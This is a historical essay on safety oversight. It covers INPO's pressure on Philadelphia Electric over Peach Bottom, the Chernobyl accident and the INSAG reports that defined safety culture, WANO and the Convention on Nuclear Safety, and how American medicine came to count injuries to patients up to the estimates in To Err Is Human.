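INPO had far more influence once the plant was closed. At Everett's request it set up a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. Philadelphia Electric sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987 without reviewing it properly with the panel. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the company had not changed how it managed its nuclear plants and any improvement was unlikely to last. A month later another INPO evaluation ended in a second rating of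 5. When INPO's team presented its findings from a further visit to company headquarters, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews about the sleeping.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He observed that the company had punished operators, supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently nobody at headquarters, and he warned that operators around the country would conclude that it had made scapegoats of their colleagues. The President's Commission had reasoned similarly about Three Mile Island. Pate also disliked the company's plan to add more people to watch the operators. It proposed new quality inspectors, advisers and review boards, as well as meetings to oversee their work.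 He thought some of these measures were necessary, but that together they would lead the plant's managers to believe that nobody trusted them to manage.

He then asked Philadelphia Electric to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners, and the chairman of the NRC. All of them could punish the company, which INPO could not do itself.

Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised "no new substantive issues", and resigned five days later. A chronology by TMIA, a campaign group, says he resigned after INPO's criticisms had been published. Other top executives also lost their jobs, and the industry concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout".

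The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. By then the closure had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine. The agency had also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present and former operators, the first it had sought against individuals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

Peach Bottom was a great victory for INPO, as people in the industry remember it, but confidential criticism alone did not achieve it. For more than two years the company received INPO's criticism, made partial changes and kept its leaders. The leaders lost their positions only after the government had closed the plant and INPO's opinion had reached people outside the company.

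### Fewer shutdowns, and who deserves the credit

Plants across the country did get better. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985, and by 2007 the average number had fallen nearly tenfold. Safety systems had to switch on about a tenth as often, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1985 level. According to Wallace, a typical plant had seven automatic scrams a year in the 1980s and none in about 2010. Its capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant makes as a share of what it could make running at full power all year, rose from 63 to 91 per cent.

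Scrams matter for safety as well as for income. Most unplanned outages begin with one, and David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, explain that the sudden stop puts extreme stress on equipment, which makes a serious accident more likely. Still, these figures mostly show how smoothly plants were running, because a plant can go years without a scram and have a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed.

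It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every company with a reactor joined, leaving no non-members to compare. In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a master's thesis at MIT, Khan (1998) tried to get round this by simulating how information moved between INPO and the industry. Khan connected this simulation to an existing computer model of an electricity company, so that the simulated company could learn from what happened elsewhere. According to Camacho's summary, plants had fewer unexpected shutdowns and spent more time at full output when the model included INPO's influence. This shows how INPO could have produced the improvement, but it can't show that INPO did, since the result depends on how much learning the modeller builds in.

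The NRC is the main other candidate for the credit, because it became much stricter at almost the same time. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as bringing a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of safety regulation. They add that state commissions also began to reject more of the operating costs that companies wanted to pass on to customers. David and colleagues, who studied how the risk of unplanned outages fell after the accident, say the NRC led the safety effort of those years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits earlier protesters, who had learned enough engineering to find the faults in particular plants, and the public scrutiny that followed the accident.

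The NRC's inspectors seem to have found INPO's work useful. In 1981 the agency sent special teams to ten plants to examine how well their owners managed them. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar but more comprehensive, and in 1982 the agency cut its own to between three and six a year. Davis-Besse, the plant whose relief valve had stuck open in 1977, lost its feedwater system in the mid-1980s through a series of equipment failures and operator errors, even though one of the NRC's management teams had inspected it in the summer of 1984. Evidently good management did not guarantee reliable equipment, or perhaps the inspectors could not recognize good management. The agency dropped its management inspections and began examining individual safety systems in depth, from their design to their testing.

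Better equipment, such as the control rooms companies redesigned after the accident, must have helped as well, and so must the staff's longer experience with their plants. Experience alone was not enough, since Peach Bottom was about ten years old when it got its first 5. New plants may have mattered more. Pate wrote in 1988 that recently opened plants had done well without exception when the owner already ran an older one. He thought this was because companies sent their best people to the new plant. If he was right, some of the improvement in the industry's average came from the addition of good new plants, though the older plants lost those people.

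Economic deregulation came too late to explain the improvements of the 1980s, but it could account for part of the rise to 91 per cent. From the late 1990s some states let companies sell their electricity at market prices, so an idle reactor directly cost its owner money. Even in the 1980s, though, companies had reasons to avoid scrams. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from a simple one costs roughly $10 million today.

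Most likely, INPO and the NRC each made the other more effective. The NRC made it expensive to run a plant badly. INPO helped companies learn how the best plants were run and gave them access to people who could show them.

### Secret grades and a paid inspector

The public, which bears much of the risk of an accident, cannot see INPO's grades. GAO found that the government had also begun to leave some of its own warnings unpublished. On about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC had decided against publishing a notice about a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry, so the public might not have known about the problem. These cases were few compared with the about 90 notices that the NRC issued each year, and companies still had to report the events. GAO nevertheless recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

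INPO officials told GAO that publishing INPO's reports would make them worse because staff would be less candid with evaluators. They said a company worried about its reputation would defend itself, and might aim only to meet the requirements. Rees defends confidentiality on similar grounds, because INPO depends on people admitting to strangers what they do badly. In 1990, a federal court accepted that the NRC could keep INPO's event reports confidential.

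The argument for confidentiality is persuasive for what operators tell evaluators at the control panel, but weaker for the overall grade. Philadelphia Electric was very defensive even in private, and years of confidential letters had less effect on its leadership than a few days of publicity. Publishing every company's grades might have done some harm, because companies would have fought over each one, but nobody tried it, so the extent of that harm is a guess.

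The other complaint is that INPO has a reason to go easy on its members, since they pay for it and their chief executives sit on its board. But a chief executive who voted for lenient inspections would get them for everyone else's plants too, including the one most likely to have an accident. INPO also paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies often can't. Whether this is enough depends on the executives continuing to believe that another company's accident would ruin them.

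Rees did not think that INPO could work alone. Its persuasion carried weight because the NRC had the legal power to close a plant, as Peach Bottom had shown. The two bodies tried to keep that threat in the background. INPO told the NRC about any serious problems it found at a plant, and from 1990 the NRC required its inspectors to read every INPO evaluation, but they were not allowed to take copies away or use the reports as grounds for action. Companies could therefore be fairly frank with INPO, though they knew the NRC would probably learn of anything really dangerous.

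### When self-regulation works

*Changing Business as Usual* describes two attempts by other industries to do something similar without the backing of a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later its chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies that had opposed government rules on coal ash adopted a voluntary plan for handling it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

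So the first condition is a government agency that can close a plant and keeps doing its own inspections. INPO supplemented the NRC. If the NRC had treated it as a replacement, INPO would have lost most of its influence over a company like Philadelphia Electric.

The companies must also know that they share the consequences of one another's failures. Nuclear operators did, because the public tended to judge them all by the worst operator. An oil company or a bank, by contrast, may hope to gain customers from a rival's disaster. Even in nuclear power, companies can lose the belief that they share the consequences, and several of the startups now designing reactors have not joined INPO.

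It helped that the companies were few and had little reason to hide things from one another. A few dozen chief executives could fit in one room and hear every grade. In the 1980s most companies sold electricity in their own territories, so one could tell another how it had avoided a scram without losing business. Firms that compete for the same customers would find it harder to share safety information, particularly if it also revealed how their products worked.

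The grades needed consequences that a chief executive would notice, such as a higher insurance premium or an awkward explanation in front of 25 other chief executives. INPO also needed the plant's own staff to speak up, because visitors see a plant for only a few weeks. The General Electric engineers learned in a few months what six evaluations had missed, and they had to bypass their employer before anyone acted.

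Wolak and Taylor compared nuclear regulation with financial regulation. They credit INPO's close monitoring and strong incentives for part of the nuclear industry's success, but conclude that some of its mechanisms cannot or should not be transferred to banking. Nuclear operators in other countries were much more like the American companies than banks were, in both their work and their fears, and after Chernobyl they set up WANO to inspect one another too.

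## Chernobyl and the naming of safety culture, 1986–1994

Early on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded while staff were testing a safety feature. By early September, 31 plant workers and firefighters had died, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people. The accident led operators outside the United States to copy INPO.

### The test

The test concerned how to keep cooling a reactor after it stops. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need more than 60 seconds to reach full speed, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016). Engineers hoped that a turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, could power the cooling pumps in the meantime. A trial the year before had failed because the turbine's power ran down too quickly, so the plant's staff wanted to try new voltage regulators.

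According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the electrical specialists who planned the test assumed it would not affect nuclear safety. On the afternoon of 25 April, operators disconnected the emergency cooling system so that it would not start by accident. Grid controllers then asked the plant to keep supplying power, and the reactor ran at half power until late that evening with its emergency cooling still off.

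Soon after midnight the reactor's power fell almost to nothing. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to bring it back, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 that the test plan required. They decided to run the test anyway. They had also blocked the automatic shutdown that would have followed when the turbine stopped.

In this type of reactor, the RBMK, the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going, and steam absorbed fewer. If more of the water boiled, the power could rise, which boiled more water. Other effects outweighed this dangerous feedback in normal operation, but not at low power with most of the control rods out.

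The rods made things worse. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully withdrawn there was water below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced this water and briefly sped up the chain reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and nearly all of them started from the top when the shift foreman ordered a scram. Soviet experts calculated that the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds. Nobody knows for certain what began the surge, but the scram probably helped destroy the reactor.

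### A report that blamed the operators

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, spoke about the accident on television on 14 May. An IAEA document quotes him drawing lessons about reliable technology and about "discipline, order and organization". In late August, a delegation of 28 Soviet specialists led by Valery Legasov presented their findings at a meeting in Vienna. Physics Today's *Soviets assess cause of Chernobyl accident* (1986) called their account very frank and noted that it put heavy blame on the reactor staff. The delegation did not mention the flaw in the rods, and said that RBMKs had operated for 100 reactor-years without any precursor to the accident.

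The IAEA's advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), had one week to write a report, now known as INSAG-1. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another. It concluded that errors and violations of procedure were the major factors, and that the root cause lay in the "human element". It also criticised the reactor's design for relying too heavily on operators and shutting down too slowly. But it could not judge whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken were good, or even whether they existed.

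The report recommended better training, audits to prevent complacency, and a senior member of the operating staff with full authority over safety. It also said plants should supplement their formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture", which it described as a process of reinforcement to use alongside "the necessary disciplinary measures". The report did not define the term, and a plant manager could reasonably have taken it to mean getting operators to follow the rules.

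### The official definition

INSAG defined safety culture five years later in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4. It is the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensures that, before any other priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". By including organisations, INSAG made clear that a careful operator was not enough if the company or the government had arranged things badly.

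INSAG-4 therefore starts with governments. It says they should give regulators enough staff, money and legal power, and protect them from interference by bodies with less responsibility for safety. Officials who regulate the economics of nuclear power should consider how their decisions affect safety, as Kemeny's commission had asked.

INSAG said managers should make clear who is responsible for what, explain to staff what could happen if they make a mistake, and not base bonuses on output alone. It wanted managers to treat most errors as something to learn from and to punish only gross negligence or repeated failings, since people who fear punishment may hide their mistakes. It also said a large organisation should have an independent safety unit that reports to senior management.

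The group wanted individuals to have a questioning attitude, work carefully and communicate well. Before starting a task, people should ask themselves whether they understand it, what could go wrong and what they would do then. If something unexpected happens, they should stop and think. The crew at Chernobyl instead carried on when the reactor did not reach the planned power.

The group expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of more than 140 numbered questions. They include whether the regulator's budgets have kept up with the industry's growth, how often production interrupts scheduled training, whether anyone can name a case in which a candidate's attitude to safety decided a promotion, and what an operator would do on finding a mistake in a written procedure. Another, for research organisations, is how someone can appeal if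 the first person they warn does nothing, a question that applies closely to Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox.

### The 1992 revision

By then two Soviet committees had re-examined the accident, and INSAG used their work to revise its account. The revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, found that several actions first reported as violations had not broken any rules.

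| What INSAG said in 1986 | What it said in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running for long below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could allow it, and had; it did not affect the accident |
| The automatic shutdown that operators blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and it might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
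| Operators left too few rods in the core | They did, but did not know how unstable this made the reactor |

The most important safety limit that the operators broke was the minimum number of control rods effectively in the core, and they had no convenient way to check that number. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Operators thought the limit was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core.

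The flaw in the rods had also come to light three years earlier, in 1983, at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Soviet Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would correct the design, but he did not, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never arise. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had exposed related weaknesses, but Chernobyl's operators did not know its cause. The Soviet assurance that there had been no precursors was therefore badly misleading.

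The warning from Davis-Besse had also failed to reach other operators before Three Mile Island, but the Soviet failure was arguably worse. The RBMK's designer had accepted that there was a problem, whereas Babcock & Wilcox never settled whether Dunn was right.

INSAG now concluded that safety culture had been deficient throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. The reactor had not met the country's own safety standards when it was designed, but the authorities had approved it anyway. The regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure to produce electricity.

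The two reports lead to different remedies. A ministry that believed the first would discipline and retrain its operators but leave the fault in the rods. After the accident, Soviet engineers made the rods work faster, added fixed absorbers to the core to weaken the steam effect, and gave operators a display of the rod reserve. These changes made a repeat less likely even with a careless crew, which supports Leveson's case for designing hazards out.

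INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly, above all in changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the state they had planned for. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, who had received a ten-year sentence for his part in the accident, disputed the new report too. He said in Nuclear Engineering International that it repeated an error about the cooling water that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

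One of INSAG's judgements shows how broad the term had become. When the group learned that the chief engineer had been entitled to disconnect the emergency cooling, it stopped calling this a violation and called it a sign of poor safety culture instead. The group had a reasonable case, since nobody needed the system off for so many hours. But if investigators can blame "culture" for an action that broke no rule and did not contribute to the accident, they can probably find a bad culture at any plant that has had an accident.

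### Is safety culture a useful idea?

Blaming an accident on poor safety culture risks circular reasoning. An investigator sees an accident, infers that the culture was poor, and then gives the poor culture as the cause. The explanation adds nothing unless somebody can recognise a poor culture without knowing about the accident.

The official definition is also vague on its most important point, which is how much attention a safety issue warrants. The sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, cites the anthropologist Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and found that the hard part was deciding how significant a problem was. The operators at Three Mile Island gave the hot drainpipe about as much attention as they thought it deserved, so telling them to give safety issues the attention they warranted would not have helped.

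Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch safety researcher, thinks the words "safety" and "culture" fit together badly, because researchers who study cultures usually try not to judge them, but nobody can be neutral about safety. His thesis, *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (2010), describes the ideal in INSAG-4 as a "safety heaven" that an organisation either has or lacks. He also argues that the core of a culture consists of assumptions its members hardly notice, so asking them about it directly is of little use. This is a serious problem for measuring culture with questionnaires. Even so, his article *(Mis)understanding safety culture and its relationship to safety management* (2010) proposes rescuing the idea of safety culture by combining several ways of studying culture.

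Silbey's main objection is that talk of a shared culture hides the fact that people in an organisation have different interests and very unequal authority, and often ends by making the lowest-ranking workers responsible for safety. An early use of the phrase "safety culture", before Chernobyl, also served to shift blame. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers said that other countries did not necessarily share America's "safety culture". Eight months later, a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had a similar accident.

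Silbey's best example is the 2005 accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. BP named workers' fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel answered that the workers were tired because management relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. BP had also been reassured by its falling rate of individual injuries, which was little guide to the risk of an explosion. But the panel itself used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times and criticised the company's leaders with it, so the term can apply to managers as well as workers.

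Silbey also argues more broadly that safety culture became popular as governments were weakening regulation and leaving individuals to bear more risk. She counted 570 articles that mentioned safety culture in the 1990s and more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007. The timing fits, but she does not claim that one trend caused the other. The official texts fit her argument less well, since INSAG-4 calls for strong, well-funded regulators and INSAG-7 blames the Soviet Union for not having such a regulator.

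The best reply to the critics is the list of questions in INSAG-4's appendix. INSAG accepted that attitudes are intangible but argued that they produce signs an inspector can look for, such as whether the safety unit reports to senior management, how many repairs are overdue and whether staff ever use the system for reporting their own errors. Inspectors can check these things before an accident, which avoids the circularity, and many of the questions are about people with power. Whether plants with better answers have fewer serious problems is a separate question, which later researchers tested with surveys. Managers can also end up treating the questions as a form to fill in, although INSAG warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist. Someone has to be in a position to ask the questions, and no Soviet inspector could have held the ministry to account for the regulator's weakness.

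### WANO and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

After Chernobyl, operators and governments each created a way for outsiders to ask such questions. The operators acted first, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Until then, the companies and state agencies that ran reactors had no organisation of their own that reached across the Cold War divide. The IAEA dealt with governments and inspected a plant only at a government's invitation. WANO's first chairman was Walter Marshall, who had led the body that generated electricity in England and Wales. It set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London.

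WANO took much of its method from INPO. Members exchanged reports of events, as Soviet operators had failed to do after Leningrad and Ignalina, and staff from Eastern and Western plants visited one another. In the early 1990s WANO began sending teams of experienced operators to evaluate plants that volunteered, and it kept their findings confidential. But it had less power than INPO to make members act on its criticism, because some operated in countries without a strong regulator.

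The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in Vienna in June 1994, dealt with that weakness. It applies to civil nuclear power plants on land and came into force in October 1996. Countries that join must have a regulator with adequate powers and money, and must keep its work separate from the promotion of nuclear energy. They must also ensure that organisations working on nuclear plants give safety due priority. The preamble mentions the wish to promote "an effective nuclear safety culture".

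The Convention relies on the opinion of other governments to enforce this. Each country reports at least every three years on how it has met its obligations, and the others question it in confidence. There are no fines or compulsory inspections. A government that cannot make an old plant safe enough should plan to close it, but it may consider the country's energy needs and the social and economic effects when deciding the date. Ukraine kept a reactor running at Chernobyl until December 2000.

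## How medicine counted the patients it injured, 1978–1999

While American nuclear operators were learning to inspect one another, most doctors still treated a medical injury as the fault of whoever had made the mistake. In *Error in Medicine* (1994), Lucian Leape, a children's surgeon turned Harvard health policy researcher, traced this attitude to their training. Doctors learn to aim for practice without mistakes, so they often have no good way of dealing with the ones they make. If good doctors do not make mistakes, a mistake must come from carelessness or ignorance, and the obvious response is to find whoever made it. Leape later told the magazine Managed Care that punishment encourages people to cover up their mistakes.

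Researchers had known for decades that these injuries were common. Leape cites a 1964 study in which treatment injured a fifth of the patients admitted to a university hospital's medical service, and a fifth of those injuries were serious or fatal. Yet the phrase "patient safety" was only beginning to catch on in health care when the National Patient Safety Foundation (1998) used it in a report.

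### Anaesthetists go first

Anaesthetists were the first specialists to study their own errors systematically. They had an unusually strong reason to, because anaesthetics don't treat disease, so when one kills a healthy person during minor surgery, nobody can blame the death on an illness.

In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues published the results of 47 interviews with anaesthetists and trainees at one teaching hospital. They borrowed their method from aviation, where researchers had asked pilots about "critical incidents", meaning errors and equipment failures that did harm or easily could have. The interviewees described 359 preventable incidents, 82 per cent of which involved human error. They repeatedly described hoses coming loose from the breathing machine, accidental changes to gas flow, and syringes holding the wrong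 drug. Patients under anaesthesia often cannot breathe for themselves, so a loose hose can kill within minutes.

*Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), reports that at least a third of the incidents Cooper's group studied involved mental errors by people who were perfectly vigilant. Anaesthetists had traditionally attributed such mishaps to a lack of vigilance, but telling these people to concentrate would not have helped.

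Cooper's team went on to interview 139 people and collect reports of more than 1,000 incidents, according to the US government's patient safety website, PSNet, which summarises the 1984 follow-up. The interviews were useful for showing where to intervene. For example, an alarm can detect a loose hose even when the anaesthetist is looking elsewhere. But interviews cannot show how often things go wrong, because people remember some incidents and forget others.

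Insurance costs helped turn the research into rules. Anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in American medicine. Harvard's teaching hospitals insured themselves jointly, and anaesthetists accounted for a far larger share of the payouts than of the doctors insured. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, monitor breathing and circulation continuously, and use an alarm to detect disconnections in the breathing circuit. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards the next year. Premiums later fell, so anaesthetists gained financially from safer practice, as nuclear companies did when their insurer charged less for plants with good grades.

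Ellison Pierce, a recent president of the society, founded APSF in 1985 with Cooper and others. Its leaders included doctors, nurses, insurers and equipment manufacturers, so the companies that could redesign a machine heard from the people who used it.

Anaesthetists often say that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 anaesthetics to 1 in 200,000. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), the report that made medical error a national issue, gives a steeper fall, from 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s to 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. On those figures, the death rate fell at least 40-fold in under two decades.

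Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist in New York, challenged the claim in 2002. He found that published death rates depended heavily on definitions. Some researchers counted every death the anaesthetic had contributed to, while others counted only deaths it had caused alone. In the two hospital networks whose records he examined, there was roughly one anaesthesia-related death for every 13,000 anaesthetics. These patients may have been sicker than average, and the figure doesn't show that monitoring failed. The new alarms and rules probably saved many lives, but nobody can work out how many by comparing an old rate with a new one that leaves out some kinds of death.

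### Thirty thousand hospital records

The count that most influenced the rest of medicine grew out of an argument about malpractice lawsuits. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) set out to measure how often treatment injured patients and how often negligence was the cause. Their project became known as the Harvard Medical Practice Study.

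The Harvard Medical Practice Study drew a random sample of patients discharged in 1984 from 51 randomly chosen hospitals in New York State. Nurses and records analysts screened 30,195 files for any of 18 warning signs, such as a death, an unplanned return to the operating room or an unusually long stay. About a quarter of the files had at least one. Two doctors independently read each of those files and scored how confident they were that treatment, and not the disease, had caused an injury that prolonged the patient's stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. An average score of 4 or more out of 6 counted as an adverse event, and a supervising doctor settled disagreements.

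Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7 per cent of patients had suffered an adverse event. Negligence, which they defined as care below the standard expected of doctors in the community, had caused 27.6 per cent of these injuries, or about one injury for every hundred patients. More than half of the injured patients recovered within a month, but 13.6 per cent of the injuries ended in death, and the reviewers found negligence in about half of the fatal cases. For the whole state, the study estimated 98,609 injuries in a year, 13,451 of them fatal.

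The injury rate varied by specialty, from 0.6 per cent for newborns to 16.1 per cent for patients having surgery on their blood vessels. The share of injuries due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties. Surgeons in the riskiest fields were sued more often, apparently because their work was more dangerous rather than because they were worse doctors.

All of this depended on doctors' judgement. To test how consistent that judgement was, a second team reviewed 318 of the files. The two teams agreed about whether there had been an adverse event in 89 per cent of them, but mostly because neither team saw one. At least one team found an adverse event in 69 files, and both did in only 35. Their findings of negligence matched less often, with at least one team finding it in 25 files and both in only 4. Kappa, a statistical measure of agreement, is 0 if reviewers agree only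 as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence.

The totals were much closer, at 48 adverse events in one review and 56 in the other, which Brennan and colleagues took as a sign that their overall estimates were accurate. The Doctors Company's *Institute of Medicine Report* (2000), a response from a malpractice insurer, compared this reasoning to not caring whether courts convict the innocent or the guilty, as long as the number of convictions matches the crime rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because a survey can get the total about right while misjudging individual patients if its errors in each direction cancel out. But two teams with the same training could also share a bias that a second review would not reveal.

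Brennan and colleagues describe a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer who died after a doctor punctured the lining of a lung while inserting a catheter. The reviewers counted the death as caused by treatment, although the patient might have had only hours or days to live. The researchers therefore warned that their count of deaths was not directly comparable, in economic terms, with deaths in car accidents, whose victims are generally younger and healthier.

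A companion paper, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991), reported that reviewers had identified errors in 58 per cent of the adverse events, about twice as many as they attributed to negligence. A surgeon who operates because all the usual signs point to appendicitis, and finds a healthy appendix, has made an error but has not been negligent. So lawsuits and disciplinary boards, even if they caught every case of negligence, would miss about half of the injuries that involved error.

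The files seldom showed why an error had happened. A doctor who missed an ectopic pregnancy might never have considered it, or might have ordered the right test but found the machine broken. Leape and colleagues cited Perrow's *Normal Accidents* to support the view that some error is inherent in everything people do. They concluded that preventing injuries would require much more than identifying who was at fault, and suggested computers that would block a drug from being dispensed to a patient with a known allergy to it.

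### Leape's case for redesigning the work

According to *Shining a light on medical errors*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the New York results led Leape to research on human error by psychologists and engineers. His *Error in Medicine* introduced doctors to this research in December 1994.

He began by arguing that people do familiar tasks almost automatically. This is fast and usually works, but it leaves them prone to slips when they are tired or interrupted. Training doesn't remove this weakness, since experts do more things automatically than beginners. A hospital patient may need more than a hundred actions in a day, so even staff who get 99 per cent of them right will make an error with most patients every day, and a hospital that relies on them to be perfect is badly planned.

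Managers should therefore redesign the work so that errors are harder to make and easier to catch. Leape recommended relying less on memory, giving staff better access to information, checking critical tasks for errors, standardising procedures where possible, and training people to identify and prevent likely mistakes. For example, a hospital can keep concentrated potassium, which can stop the heart, off ordinary wards so that a tired nurse cannot pick it up there instead of something harmless.

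Leape asked doctors to accept Reason's view of latent failures, but he had little proof that it would work in hospitals. His best examples came from aviation. His best medical example was anaesthesia, where a few machines do much of the dangerous work and engineers can fit them with alarms. There is no such obvious place for an alarm that would catch a missed diagnosis. The approach also left open what to do about doctors who really were careless. In 1991 Leape and his colleagues had called better ways of finding and disciplining negligent doctors "equally important", but supporters of redesign sometimes forgot this.

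### An overdose at Dana-Farber

That same month Betsy Lehman, a 39-year-old health columnist at the Boston Globe, died at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Her experimental treatment for breast cancer called for a very high dose of cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug, spread over four days. A doctor wrote the order so that she received the full four-day dose each day, and pharmacists and nurses carried it out. Another woman received a similar overdose and survived with heart damage. The hospital did not discover the mistake until February 1995, when a staff member reviewed the trial's data.

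The fourfold overdose was easy to miss because the correct dose was already extreme and staff expected patients on this treatment to become very ill. No computer blocked the order, and each person who handled it could assume that someone more expert had checked it.

After the Globe reported the error, the physician-in-chief stepped down. The hospital installed a computer system that rejected excessive doses, involved its trustees directly in overseeing safety, and later added patients and their relatives to its committees. Outside the hospital, the older approach persisted, and in 1999 the state's nursing board was still pursuing nurses who had carried out the order.

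Dana-Farber became the standard example of a hospital that changed how it worked after a patient's death. Publicity probably prompted the changes as much as any theory of error did, as it had at Peach Bottom. Other hospitals had also made fatal drug errors, but Dana-Farber's drew more attention because it killed a journalist from the city's leading newspaper.

### *To Err Is Human*

The Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the American government on health, released *To Err Is Human* in November 1999. The report opened with Lehman's death. Leape sat on the committee responsible for it, which took its account of error from Reason. In the chapter on hospitals, the committee compared errors to mosquitoes and said that swatting them one at a time was useless without draining the swamp. The committee also said that people must still be vigilant and answer for their actions.

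In a 1997 poll that the Institute of Medicine cites, three-quarters of people thought that keeping health professionals with bad track records from treating patients would be a very effective way to prevent mistakes. The institute's committee suggested that hospitals had faced less pressure than airlines partly because hospitals usually injure patients one at a time, while a plane crash kills many people at once.

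Most newspaper readers learned mainly that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospitals each year, more than died on the roads. Parsi (2004), in *To Err is Human: Understanding the Data*, complains that people often cite the report as a study that demonstrated this number of deaths. The committee had applied rates from New York and from a later study of Colorado and Utah to the 33.6 million admissions to American hospitals in 1997, and had collected no new data on errors.

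*Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 15,000 Colorado and Utah records from 1992, using methods similar to those of the New York study. It found a slightly lower rate of injury, and the share of injuries that ended in death was half that in New York. The table shows the calculation with each set of rates.

| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
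|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions, 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Share of patients injured | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Patients injured | 1,243,000 | 974,000 |
| Share of injuries ending in death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Deaths after an injury | 169,000 | 64,000 |
| Share of injuries judged preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Preventable deaths | 98,000 | 34,000 |
| The Institute's published estimate | 98,000 | 44,000 |

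The New York rates give the published figure almost exactly. Its similarity to the number of injuries in New York State, 98,609, is a coincidence. The Colorado and Utah rates give about 34,000 deaths rather than the published 44,000. To reach 44,000, the committee would have had to treat about 68 per cent of the fatal injuries as preventable. It may have had data that supported a higher share, but it did not explain its method. In *Costs of Medical Injuries in Utah and Colorado*, Thomas and colleagues judged 265 of 459 injuries preventable, but even that share, 58 per cent, gives only about 37,000 deaths.

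In *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, Sox and Woloshin (2000) could not reconstruct the lower figure either. They confirmed the injury rates but thought the estimate of preventable deaths was the least well supported part of the report.

### What the estimate depends on

The share of injuries that end in death has the largest effect on the estimate. If the New York calculation used 6.6 per cent instead of 13.6 per cent and nothing else changed, the estimate would fall from 98,000 deaths to about 48,000. The higher share came from only 173 deaths, according to Relias Media's *University study identifies problems with IOM report*. The Institute suggested that medicine might have changed between 1984 and 1992, or that the states had different patients and health systems, but nobody knew which explanation was right.

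The calculation also assumes that fatal injuries were as likely to be preventable as injuries in general, since the 58 per cent figure covers both fatal and non-fatal injuries. Some evidence supports this assumption. In *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, Leape used unpublished data to say that 88 per cent of the New York deaths attributed to error involved negligence. Negligence accounted for 51 per cent of all deaths from adverse events, so error accounted for about 58 per cent of them (51 ÷ 0.88).

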